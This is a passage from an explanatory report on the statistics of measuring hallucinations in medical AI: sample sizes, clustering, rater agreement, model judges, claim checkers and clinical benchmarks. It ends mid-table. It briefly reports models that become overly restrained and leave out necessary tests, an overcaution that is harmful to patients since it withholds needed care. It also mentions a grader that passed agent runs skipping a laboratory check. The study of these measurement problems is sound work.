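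Each row below is a 50% relative reduction.

| Rate without the method | Rate with the method | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 80 |
| 20% | 10% | 200 |
| 8% | 4% | 550 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 23,500 |

Halving an error rate is much harder to detect when the rate is already low, so as models improve, tests will need to grow to detect the same relative reduction. The tests of 50 or fewer queries that were common in Lee and colleagues' review can detect large improvements in poor systems but are unlikely to distinguish two good ones.

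Giving both systems the same questions can reduce the number of questions a comparison needs. To detect a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1%, a paired test would need about 800 questions if the new system failed only on questions that the old one also got wrong. If the two systems' errors were unrelated, it would need about 2,300, almost as many as an unpaired test. Most real comparisons probably fall in between, because some questions are hard for every model.

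### Answers that are not independent

These formulas assume that each case adds completely new information, but often it doesn't. If a model misunderstands a patient's main complaint, several sentences in the note may be wrong for the same reason. If researchers ask a model the same question four times, the answers will probably be similar.

Statisticians call a group of related observations a cluster, and they use the design effect to estimate how much information the clustering costs:

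design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of observations in each cluster, and r measures how alike observations in the same cluster are. It is 0 when they are no more alike than observations from different clusters, and 1 when they are identical. Dividing the total number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would be equally informative.

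*Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* examined 1,876 answers from seven models over four rounds, which works out at 67 cases and 268 answers per model. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hallucinated in 57 of its answers, or 21.3%, with a published confidence interval of 16.7% to 26.6%. An interval based on 268 independent answers would be about that wide. If r, the correlation between a model's answers to the same case, were 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, the effective sample size would be 107, and the interval would be about 14% to 29%. If the model made the same errors in every round, the effective sample size would be 67, the number of cases.

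Repeating a question shows whether a model's answers are stable. But four answers to each of 67 questions are less informative about a clinic's range of patients than one answer to each of 268 questions.

The clustering in Asgari and colleagues' study is much heavier. Nearly all of the 12,999 sentences describe the same 25 mock consultations, or about 520 sentences per consultation. Even if sentences about the same consultation were only slightly alike, with an r of 0.01, the design effect would be about 6.2 and the effective sample size about 2,100. The confidence interval for the 1.47% would widen from roughly 1.3–1.7% to 0.9–2.0%. Asgari and colleagues don't report r, so this is only an illustration. They say they kept the number of transcripts small so that doctors could check more configurations, which is reasonable for comparing prompts but less suitable for estimating how often a product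 will make errors with thousands of different patients.

In the cancer study, Nishisako and colleagues calculated that they needed a sample of 372 and reached it by counting all six chatbots' answers to the 62 questions. Answers to the same question are likely to be related, as with the three chatbots that recommended the same mushroom. The statistical model included terms for answer length and for whether the website covered a question, but apparently none for the individual question.

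### Many comparisons

The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely one is to show an impressive difference by chance. If six independent comparisons between equal systems each use a 5% significance threshold, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^6, or 26%.

A similar problem arises when researchers try many versions of a system and report the best. Asgari and colleagues describe a change of prompt that reduced major hallucinations by 75%, from four to one. If both prompts were equally good, five errors would split at least this unevenly 37.5% of the time. If 18 equally good prompts each produced four major hallucinations on average, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one of them produced one or none, which would look like a reduction of at least 75%.

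Some of their other results are much stronger. Over four versions of another prompt, major omissions fell from 61 to 0, far too large a drop to attribute to luck. But the researchers revised the prompts after seeing the errors in these same consultations, so the final version may work better on them than on new ones. Finding no major omissions in 25 notes is also compatible with a true rate of up to 14% of notes containing one.

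Williams and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing two random samples of 100 visits, using the first to write their prompt and measuring errors only on the second. Their results are worse than those of the best configurations in the other study, but are a fairer guide to results for the next 100 patients, at least with the same model and the same kind of redacted notes.

### A well-reported comparison

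Qin, Shao and colleagues (2026) deal with most of these difficulties in *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems*. They put 108 questions about heart failure to four chatbots in August 2025 and checked all 432 responses against clinical guidelines and other evidence. They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained at least one clinically meaningful statement that was wrong, unsupported, too general or potentially misleading for patients.

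| Chatbot | Responses with a hallucination (of 108) | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 | 5.6% | 2.6% to 11.6% |
| ChatGPT | 8 | 7.4% | 3.8% to 13.9% |
| Copilot | 10 | 9.3% | 5.1% to 16.2% |
| Perplexity | 16 | 14.8% | 9.3% to 22.7% |

Qin and colleagues calculated the intervals with the Wilson method, which works well for small counts. They give the unit, the denominator and the number of errors with each percentage, so readers can check the arithmetic.

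Because all four chatbots answered the same questions, the researchers used paired tests. Cochran's Q, which tests whether the four rates differ at all, gave a p-value of 0.002. A second analysis that treated each question as a cluster gave 0.006. They then compared the chatbots in all six possible pairs and multiplied each p-value by six, a safeguard called the Bonferroni correction. Two differences remained significant: Perplexity was worse than DeepSeek (p = 0.012) and worse than ChatGPT (p = 0.047).

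The paper therefore doesn't rank all four models or claim that DeepSeek, which had the fewest errors, is more accurate than ChatGPT or Copilot.

The p-values also show how the errors overlapped. Perplexity had eight more hallucinated responses than ChatGPT. A corrected p-value of 0.047 fits only if Perplexity alone hallucinated on eight questions and ChatGPT alone on none. The same split gave a p-value of 0.008 in the contrast-media study (0.0078 before rounding), and multiplying by six to correct it gives 0.047. So Perplexity hallucinated on every question where ChatGPT did and, by the same reasoning, on every question where DeepSeek did. Some of the 108 questions were evidently hard for several chatbots, which is why pairing was so useful. A standard unpaired test would have given a p-value of about 0.08 for ChatGPT and Perplexity, even before correction.

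Qin and colleagues graded severity separately and rated every hallucination low or moderate. A high rating would have meant that the statement could encourage unsafe action, delay emergency care or contradict core treatment. For any one chatbot, zero high-severity errors in 108 responses is still consistent with a true rate of up to 3.4%.

Even good statistics can't separate causes that a study's design has mixed together. Perplexity and Copilot searched the web before answering, while ChatGPT and DeepSeek did not. The two that searched had the highest hallucination rates, but they also differed from the others in their models and instructions. The study shows that Perplexity did worse on these questions in August 2025, but not whether web search was the reason.

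## Who judges the answers

A confidence interval accounts for chance in the choice of cases, but not for errors in judging the answers. A doctor may overlook a wrong dose, and a program may flag a true statement as a hallucination. If a judge makes more mistakes with one system's answers than with another's, a study can report a reduction in hallucinations that never happened.

### Clinicians

A clinician judging an answer usually also sees the question and a guideline or patient record to check it against, and gives the answer a label or a score. Researchers generally test other kinds of judge against clinicians' verdicts. But clinicians often disagree with each other, and the simplest measure of agreement can hide this.

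Suppose two doctors read 100 answers and each finds five hallucinations, but none in common. They agree on 90% of the answers, because they both passed the same 90. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two doctors who each flagged 5% of answers at random would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of all answers. With an observed agreement of 90%, kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1.

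Clinicians in one study agreed least about the statements that a hallucination study counts. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) had three clinicians label each of 13,290 statements from hospital summaries as supported, not supported or not addressed by the patient's record. On short claims from model-written summaries, any two clinicians agreed 88.5% of the time, but agreement fell to 34.0% when at least one of the three had chosen "not supported". A two-to-one split gives 33%, because only one of the three possible pairs agrees. The study's totals imply that all three chose "not supported" for fewer than one in ten of the statements where any of them did.

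When raters disagree, the hallucination rate also depends on how researchers combine their verdicts. If two doctors each flag 8 of 100 answers and five of the flagged answers are the same, the rate is 5% when both must flag an answer and 11% when one is enough. Using a single rater avoids this choice, but readers then can't tell how much another rater would have differed. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) compared judges of hospital summaries with the majority vote of seven physicians. A single physician's agreement with that vote had a kappa of 0.67.

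Many studies blind their raters, hiding which system wrote each answer, to keep hopes for a new method from affecting the scores. But raters may still be able to tell from the answers themselves. In *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* (Prabha, Collaco and colleagues, 2026), three blinded experts rated advice on recovering from surgery. The baseline's answers averaged 562 words and those of the three improved systems averaged 105 to 145, so a rater could probably have guessed which answers came from the baseline.

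Some studies ask clinicians which answer they prefer, which is quicker than looking for errors. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, in *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, collected 18,685 blinded comparisons of 13 models from 736 clinicians on the MOOVE platform. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmfulness, with negative scores for unsafe, misleading or inadequate content. Models that clinicians often preferred could still have substantial rates of negative ratings, and the failures varied between medical specialties. Doctors may like a clear and thorough answer but overlook one dangerous line in it or give that line little weight.

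### Word-overlap and embedding scores

Automatic text scores are much cheaper. They require a reference answer, normally written by a person, and measure how closely the model's text resembles it. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. A common version of both is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × matches / (items in the output + items in the reference)

ROUGE-1 compares words, and ROUGE-2 compares word pairs. Suppose the reference is "Take 5 mg of warfarin once a day and do not take ibuprofen." Warfarin prevents blood clots, and taking it with ibuprofen can cause serious bleeding.

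| Model's output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| The same sentence with "50 mg" | 92% | 83% |
| The same sentence without "not" | 96% | 87% |
| "Your warfarin dose is 5 mg daily. Avoid ibuprofen." | 36% | 10% |

The two dangerous outputs score far higher than the correct one, because each differs from the reference by a single word.

BERTScore uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that retrieval systems also use to compare meanings. It matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, taking context into account, and averages the similarities. This treats paraphrases more fairly because "daily" and "day" have similar embeddings, but so do "5" and "50". If the similarity between "5" and "50" were 0.8 and the other 12 words matched perfectly, the score would fall only from 1 to 0.98. In a 300-word summary, the same mistake would barely change the score.

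The reference can also be wrong. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared clinicians' notes from two public datasets with transcripts of the consultations. By their strict standard, the notes averaged 10.7 material discrepancies in one dataset and 7.1 in the other, most often missing facts. A model graded against these notes would lose points for correctly recording a fact that the clinician left out.

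### Checking claims one by one

A claim checker splits a text into statements and tests each against a source. Many checkers use atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own. "She has asthma and takes salbutamol" contains two, so a checker can accept the claim about asthma and reject the one about the drug.

Chung and colleagues built VeriFact, which checks text about a patient against that patient's record. It splits both the text and the earlier clinical notes into statements. For each statement in the text, it retrieves up to 50 related statements from the notes, and a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, returns one of the three verdicts with a reason. One model-written summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason a patient needed a breathing tube. The nursing notes attributed the tube to a procedure, so VeriFact returned "not supported".

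The test used records of 100 intensive care patients. For each patient, Chung and colleagues took a doctor's summary and had Llama write another from the notes. They then split both summaries into atomic claims and, separately, into sentences. Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling these statements, about two and a half minutes per label. The final label was the majority vote of three clinicians, and other clinicians settled the 478 cases in which all three disagreed. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) released the final dataset as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*. It contains 13,070 statements, along with verdicts from several newer models.

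In the 2025 paper, VeriFact's best results on the model-written summaries matched the final label for 88.8% of atomic claims and 92.7% of sentences. Chung and colleagues compare this with how often two clinicians agreed, and suggest that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician. But matching a majority vote is easier than matching another individual. When three clinicians split two to one, two of them match the majority, but only one of the three possible pairs agrees. The middle row of the table gives an estimate, based on this difference, of how often one clinician matched the majority.

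| Model-written summaries | Atomic claims | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians agree with each other | 88.5% | 84.7% |
| One clinician matches the majority (estimate) | about 94% | about 92% |
| VeriFact matches the final label | 88.8% | 92.7% |

On this comparison, VeriFact did about as well as a clinician at judging sentences and worse at judging atomic claims. The estimate somewhat overstates the clinicians' performance, because each clinician's own vote counts towards the majority.

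VeriFact was good at recognising supported statements but poor at distinguishing "not supported" from "not addressed". This may not matter for a hallucination count, since both can mean that the model made something up. Merging the two labels raised agreement on the doctors' own summaries by 10 to 15 percentage points, but only to about 79%. The doctors knew things that were not in the available notes. A hospital would face the same problem if doctors added their own knowledge to a model's draft before the check.

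The search for evidence also affects the verdicts. In one setup, VeriFact's agreement rose from 70.9% to 88.8% when it retrieved 50 statements for each atomic claim instead of five. A checker with a weak search will label true statements unsupported and report too many hallucinations. The order of the evidence can also matter. One claim was that a patient's confusion came from taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. VeriFact rejected it when the most relevant notes came first and accepted it when the same notes were in chronological order. Neither ordering was clearly better overall.

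VeriFact treats the patient's record as true, so it will accept an old misdiagnosis that a model copies into a summary. It also can't detect omissions, since it checks only what is in the summary.

The splitting step can introduce errors. One summary listed several tests and then several conditions they had ruled out. Llama extracted from it the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no infection around the eye, which such a scan cannot show. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) found in *FactEHR* that models differ widely in how they split clinical notes, with Llama 3 producing fewer and less consistent facts than Gemini. Splitting the same note into more claims can therefore lower its hallucination rate.

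### Model judges and rubrics

A model judge is a language model that grades another model's output. It receives the output, instructions and usually a source or reference answer, and returns a verdict or score. Many researchers also give it a rubric, which lists the qualities to grade and describes what each score means.

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents PDSQI-9, a rubric for scoring summaries of patients' notes. Its nine items cover whether a summary is accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct, free of stigmatizing language and supported by citations, and whether it brings the patient's information together. Hallucinations lower the accuracy score and omissions lower the thoroughness score, but the rubric does not produce a count of either.

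The researchers tested the rubric before recommending it, which few studies in this field do. Seven physicians trained on example cases, then spent about ten minutes evaluating each summary of real notes. Junior and senior physicians gave similar scores, and the rubric clearly distinguished good summaries from ones the researchers had made bad on purpose.

The physicians agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.867 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this figure is for the average of several raters' scores. If there were five raters, the standard conversion would give only about 0.57 for a single physician. The deliberately bad summaries probably raised the ICC too, because raters agree more easily when quality varies a lot.

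Model judges can apply the same rubric. According to the review *Artificial Authority*, a judge running on OpenAI's o3-mini reached an ICC of 0.818 with clinicians and took 22 seconds per summary. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a jury of models instead checked each summary for key facts that clinicians had said it should contain. The jury's kappa with the seven-physician majority was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for the single physician.

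That jury had a list of facts to look for. Without one, model judges are poor at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note lower, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50%. Eight versions of a judge achieved 79% to 94% when the error was added or altered text, but only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing.

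Rewording the instructions or asking the judge eight times didn't solve the problem. Making the judge list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped, but one version of this still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, along with 6.2% of the correct notes. Fox works for Composo, whose own judge was among those tested and did no better than the others on omissions.

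Combining different kinds of judge can also catch more errors. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted errors in the work of AI agents that carry out clinical tasks. A majority vote of model judges detected 87% of them and a program with fixed rules detected 71%, but together they detected 97%. The benchmark's original grader accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check.

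### A judge that agreed less on better systems

Prabha and colleagues used both a model judge and a clinician to measure hallucinations, so the judge's scores can be checked against the clinician's for each system. They tested four versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 150 invented questions. One was unmodified, one had further training on example answers (fine-tuning), one used retrieval, and one used both fine-tuning and retrieval. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared each answer with a reference and scored it from 1 (no hallucination) to 5 (severe unsupported content). One blinded clinician also scored the answers.

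The last column of the table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters rank the answers in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

| System | Judge's mean score | Clinician's mean score | Standard deviation of judge's scores | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.64 | 0.90 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Retrieval | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
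| Both | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

The judge may have been worse at assessing the improved systems. Prabha and colleagues suggest that automated evaluation is less reliable for complex or nuanced answers. If the improvements removed the obvious errors, the remaining ones could be harder for a model to recognise. The judge would then miss a larger share of the improved systems' errors, and the reported reduction in hallucinations could be overstated.

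The fall could also come from the narrower range of scores. Small differences between two raters' scores have little effect on how they rank answers that range from terrible to perfect, but can change the ranking when nearly every answer deserves a 1 or a 2.

The variance of the scores (the standard deviation squared) shows how large this effect could be. It was 2.69 for the unmodified model and 0.49 with retrieval. If the judge and the clinician were equally noisy, the unmodified model's correlation of 0.90 would mean that about 10% of its variance, or 0.27, was noise. The same amount of noise with retrieval would have lowered the correlation to (0.49 − 0.27) / 0.49 = 0.45. The actual figure was 0.80. This calculation is crude, because these are rank correlations and there is little room for noise when most answers score 1. But the narrower range could explain the whole fall without any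 change in the judge.

A table showing which answers the judge and the clinician each flagged would reveal whether the judge missed a larger share of the errors in the improved systems, which correlations alone can't establish.

The clinician's average scores fell by almost as much as the judge's, so the judge probably did not create the reduction. But the choice of questions and instructions may have created much of it. Thirty of the 150 questions had nothing to do with recovering from surgery. The improved systems were instructed to refuse such questions, while the unmodified model had no such instructions and answered all 30. If those answers each scored 5 instead of 1, they would account for 0.8 points of the roughly 1-point fall. Prabha and colleagues also say that the difference in instructions probably affected the hallucination scores.

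### How a judge's errors change the rate

Two numbers describe a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated answers that it flags, and specificity is the share of sound answers that it passes. The observed rate includes the hallucinations it catches and the sound answers it flags by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

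Rearranging this gives a way to correct the observed rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a baseline and a new system each hallucinate in 5% of their answers, and a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 for both. Its specificity is 0.97 for the baseline and 0.99 for the new system.

| | Baseline | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations flagged | 0.90 × 5% = 4.5% | 0.90 × 5% = 4.5% |
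| Sound answers flagged | 0.03 × 95% = 2.85% | 0.01 × 95% = 0.95% |
| Observed rate | 7.4% | 5.5% |

The study would report a relative reduction of 26%, although the two systems are equally good. A larger sample would only make the false result look more certain.

Retrieval could easily cause such a difference in specificity. A system with retrieval tends to repeat the wording of its documents, so a judge that checks answers against those documents can easily confirm its true statements. The baseline may phrase the same facts differently or add true facts that the documents don't contain, and the judge may flag these as unsupported.

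Researchers who use the correction have to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each system, by having people check a sample of its verdicts. The sample has to be large because small differences in specificity change the corrected rate substantially. If the baseline's specificity were 0.95 or 0.99 instead of 0.97, the same observed rate of 7.35% (before rounding) would correspond to a true rate of 2.8% or 7.1%. Estimating a specificity of 0.97 to within about one percentage point takes roughly 1,100 sound answers. Checking that many by hand removes much of the saving from using a model judge, although researchers could reuse the estimate in later tests with the same system, judge and kind of question.

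### Alarms when errors are rare

Hospitals may also want to use a judge to warn doctors about false statements. Researchers often test such detectors on sets in which half the items contain an error. In a set of 1,000 claims like this, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 450 of the 500 false claims and 50 of the 500 true ones, so 90% of its alarms are right.

If only 2% of 1,000 claims are false, as might happen in everyday use, the same detector flags 18 of the 20 false claims and 98 of the 980 true ones. Only 18 of its 116 alarms, about 16%, are right. A doctor who finds that most alarms are wrong may stop reading them.

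A useless error detector can also look good on a test set where many of the notes contain errors. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) gave 15 models pairs of clinical notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. The notes in each pair differed in one sentence, which was wrong in only one of them. The models saw each note separately and had to decide whether it contained an error.

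F1, a common summary score for detectors, combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are right. Each pair of notes has one with an error and one without, so a model that flags every note finds all the errors and half its alarms are right, which gives a respectable F1 of 0.67. But it never classifies both notes in a pair correctly. Random guessing would do so for 25% of pairs. In the study, 13 of the 15 models averaged less than that, even though F1 scores reached 0.80. Gemma 3-4B, for example, flagged 94% of the notes with errors and 93% of those without.

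A model can get both notes right in fewer than 25% of pairs, the rate expected from coin tosses, and still have learned something from the notes. Coin tosses are independent, but a model tends to give the same answer to two nearly identical notes, so it gets one of them wrong. Qwen 3-32B, the best of the 15 models, got both notes right in 28% of pairs. Its other published rates imply that it got both wrong in only about 7%. So when it gave different answers to the two notes, it was right about four times out of five.

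The models were also better at finding the suspicious sentence than at judging it. On one English test set, when a model flagged both notes, it cited the sentence with the error about 70% of the time on average. Zhang and Beheshti suggest that such models could pick out passages for a clinician to check, if errors are common enough to justify the false alarms.

All 15 were open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, which a hospital could run on its own computers. On one of the English sets, the researchers also tested GPT-5 mini, which got both notes right in 42.3% of pairs, compared with 24.3% for the best of the 15. Fox and colleagues used notes from the same benchmark to test a judge running on another GPT model. It detected 51.3% of the errors when they allowed it to flag 10% of the correct notes. In a hospital where 2% of notes contained such an error, about one in ten of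 the notes it flagged would contain one.

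## Whether larger benchmarks and stress tests predict safety

To improve on small synthetic tests, several groups have built benchmarks with more realistic cases, more models and more doctors. These can reveal dangerous advice that a count of false statements would miss. But scores on one benchmark predict scores on another only moderately well, and almost nobody has checked whether they predict what happens in a clinic.

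### Severe errors in 100 real consultations

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested 31 models on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care. The researchers chose 100 of 16,399 such electronic consultations, ten from each of ten specialties, and changed details that could identify a patient. In 61% of the cases, specialists also made small corrections or added missing facts, because a model could not open the patient's chart as a specialist would.

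The answer to such a question is a plan of tests, drugs, referrals and advice. To grade the plans, the researchers had eight models suggest good and bad actions for each case. Merging the duplicates left 4,249 actions. Three physicians independently rated each one, giving 12,747 ratings. The physicians judged whether an action's benefits outweighed its harms, and how badly a patient could be hurt if a doctor took a harmful action or left out a necessary one. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians called it severe.

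| | Severe errors in 100 cases | Cases with at least one severe error |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest figure among the 31 models | 11.8 | 8.7% |
| Highest figure among the 31 models | 40.1 | 22.2% |
| Reassuring every patient and doing nothing else | 29 | about 29% |

The worst models did more potential harm than doing nothing when measured by the total number of severe errors, but every model did less when measured by the number of cases with at least one. The results differ because a model can make several severe errors in one case, whereas doing nothing usually produced only one.

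The published confidence interval for the 22.2% is narrow (21.6% to 22.8%) because the researchers ran each model 20 times, but every run used the same 100 cases. If 22 of 100 randomly chosen cases contained a severe error, the interval would be about 14% to 31%, which is a better guide to the uncertainty about other consultations.

Omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test, made up 76.6% of the severe errors. Part of that share comes from the list of actions, since choosing actions at random would have given 63.9%. Even so, a hallucination count would usually miss this kind of error. If a model made 12 severe errors in 100 cases, nine of them omissions and three harmful recommendations, a method that prevented two of the harmful recommendations would cut severe errors by only 17%. If the method also made the model more cautious, so that it left out two more necessary tests,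 the total would stay at 12.

The results suggest this risk is real. OpenAI's o3 mini was best at avoiding actions of doubtful value, but it recommended everything important in only 28.2% of cases, the lowest share of any model. LiSA 1.0, a commercial system that retrieves medical documents, had the highest share, at 67.1%. Models were safest when moderately restrained. GPT-5 was restrained by default, and its safety score improved when the researchers encouraged it to recommend more.

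LiSA was also among the models with the fewest severe errors, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, did about as well. Wu and colleagues asked seven companies that sell medical retrieval systems to take part, but only two agreed and had a suitable connection, so the benchmark provides little evidence about retrieval in general.

Ten internal medicine physicians answered 30 of the cases, using internet searches and reference works but no AI. On safety, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points above the physicians, and the weakest models scored 19.2 points below them. A hospital could reasonably conclude that some models give safer advice than a generalist on questions like these. Wu and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to hospital inpatients or to simple primary care visits.

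The true number of omissions may also be higher, because the list of actions came from models. If none of the eight listed a necessary test, the benchmark could not count its omission.

### Predicting one test from another

Wu and colleagues compared the safety scores with the models' published results on other benchmarks. The correlation was 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 0.64 with LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. A linear relationship with either benchmark therefore explains less than half of the variation in safety scores (37% and 41%, the squares of the correlations).

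A correlation can also be turned into the chance that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen models is also the safer one. If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, this is

chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

For correlations of 0.61 and 0.64, the chance that the higher-scoring of two models is also the safer one is 71% and 72%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The chance is lower when the two scores are similar, as they are likely to be when a hospital compares the leading models. The correlations are also uncertain. If all 31 models had a GPQA-Diamond score, the 95% confidence interval for 0.61 would be about 0.33 to 0.79.

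Scores on MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions, did not correlate significantly with safety. A model's age, size or use of step-by-step reasoning did not predict its safety score either, so a hospital can't assume that a newer or larger model gives safer advice.

*Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) looked for a similar relationship by comparing 702 results on clinical tasks, from 168 papers and 85 models, with the models' benchmark scores. MedQA was the best predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.59. But GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, reached 0.54, and the programming test HumanEval 0.52. MedQA may therefore predict clinical results mostly because it reflects general ability, rather than anything specific to medicine.

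MedQA scores predicted performance better for diagnosis and treatment than for communicating with patients or extracting information from clinical text. The last two tasks are closer to the drafting and summarising that many doctors now use AI for.

Even 0.59 may overstate how well MedQA predicts performance in a clinic. Of the clinical results that Kim and Yoon call "real-world", 78% came from written cases, quizzes or board exams, and 66% from multiple-choice questions. The study therefore mostly compares one kind of test with another. About 42% of the medical benchmark scores were also missing, so the researchers estimated them from the available scores.

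Benchmark developers have rarely checked whether scores match performance in real clinical use. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) assessed 56 medical benchmarks with MedCheck, a list of 46 criteria that includes this comparison. Only one benchmark came with any such evidence, and that was preliminary. Another 28 discussed the connection only in theory, and the rest didn't address it. The published percentages (2%, 53% and 45%) fit a total of 53 benchmarks, so three seem to be missing from this count.

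Almost nine in ten benchmarks also did not test robustness, which is whether a model can handle small changes to its input. A language model scored the benchmarks first, and three researchers checked and corrected its scores. They used only public documents, so they may have missed developers' unpublished validation work.

Chen and colleagues tried to supply some of the missing evidence by comparing three benchmarks with performance on 100 cases from the *JAMA* Clinical Challenge, a series of published diagnostic puzzles. MedQA's correlation with those cases was 0.946, but it came from only three models and was not statistically significant. With three points, a correlation has to exceed 0.997 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Published puzzles are also a poor substitute for observing a model in use.

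### HealthBench and OpenAI's own reductions

OpenAI has built two of the most prominent health benchmarks. The first, HealthBench, has 5,000 conversations, some synthetic and others written by people trying to make models fail. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* lists emergencies, uncertainty and global health among the benchmark's seven themes. Physicians wrote the 48,562 criteria used to grade responses.

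GPT-4.1 decides whether a response meets each criterion. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. This is a modest standard because clinicians often disagree about unsupported statements.

HealthBench grades each response against a set of criteria, which add points for good content and subtract points for harmful or incorrect content. The score is the total divided by the maximum possible. Suppose the maximum is 20 points. A response that earns 15 but loses 5 for a wrong drug dose scores 50%, and so does one that contains no errors but leaves out advice worth 10. An overall HealthBench score therefore can't be converted into a hallucination rate.

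HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, covers clinicians' use of AI. In OpenAI's tests, physicians with internet access and unlimited time scored 43.7, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and the same model in the product ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and 52.1% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and used GPT-5.4 to grade them. The September scores are also adjusted for response length, so they may not be directly comparable with April's.

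The benchmark deliberately contains difficult material. Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples came from physicians trying to expose weaknesses, and that the hardest conversations were overrepresented by a factor of 3.5. Including so many hard cases helps distinguish between good models, but it makes the average score a poor guide to everyday use, where hard conversations are less common.

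OpenAI's charts for GPT-5 include hallucination rates for HealthBench Hard, a set of conversations that were difficult for earlier models, and for general ChatGPT traffic. The table gives the rates for older and newer models, with the relative reduction in brackets.

| Change of model | Hallucinations on HealthBench Hard | Responses in general traffic with a major false claim | False claims in general traffic, as a share of all claims |
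|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 15.8% to 3.6% (77%) | 20.6% to 11.6% (44%) | 12.9% to 9.6% (26%) |
| o3 to GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 12.9% to 1.6% (88%) | 22.0% to 4.8% (78%) | 12.7% to 4.5% (65%) |

Replacing GPT-4o with the faster version of GPT-5 reduced hallucinations by 77%, 44% or 26%, depending on the queries and on what OpenAI counted. The traffic was not limited to health, so the figures may differ because GPT-5 improved more on medical questions than on others. The way OpenAI chose the hard conversations may also have widened the gap. If it included conversations because older models did badly on them, some of those bad results were probably bad luck, and a new model would look better even if it were no more reliable.

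OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reports that the share of health responses with at least one flagged factuality issue had fallen by 71% in two months. The figure comes from automated monitors on actual ChatGPT conversations, which include billions of health messages a week, so neither sample size nor the realism of the queries is a concern.

But OpenAI does not give the starting rate, so readers can't tell how many responses still have a problem. It also does not report how often the monitors miss false statements or flag true ones, so the real improvement could be smaller or larger than 71%. Physicians could largely settle both questions by checking a few thousand responses from each period without knowing which model wrote them.

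### Stress tests

A stress test uses queries built to provoke errors. In *Multi-model assurance analysis*, Omar and colleagues (2025) planted one false detail, such as a nonexistent disease or laboratory test, in each of 300 invented cases. They counted a hallucination when a model repeated the detail or elaborated on it. The worst of six models did so in 82% of its outputs. Adding a short warning to the prompt reduced the average hallucination rate across the six models from 66% to 44%.

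Some of these outputs would pass a hallucination test that checks only whether an output is faithful to its source. A summary that repeats an invented disease from a patient's note would not be counted as an error in such a test.

The 82% also can't be read as the chance that a clinician will receive a false answer, since every case contained a trap. The overall rate in practice depends on how common such inputs are:

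overall rate = share with a false detail × stress-test rate + share without × ordinary rate

The table uses the averages of 66% and 44%, and assumes that the models hallucinate in 2% of ordinary cases with or without the warning.

| Share of cases with a false detail | Overall rate without the warning | Overall rate with the warning | Relative reduction |
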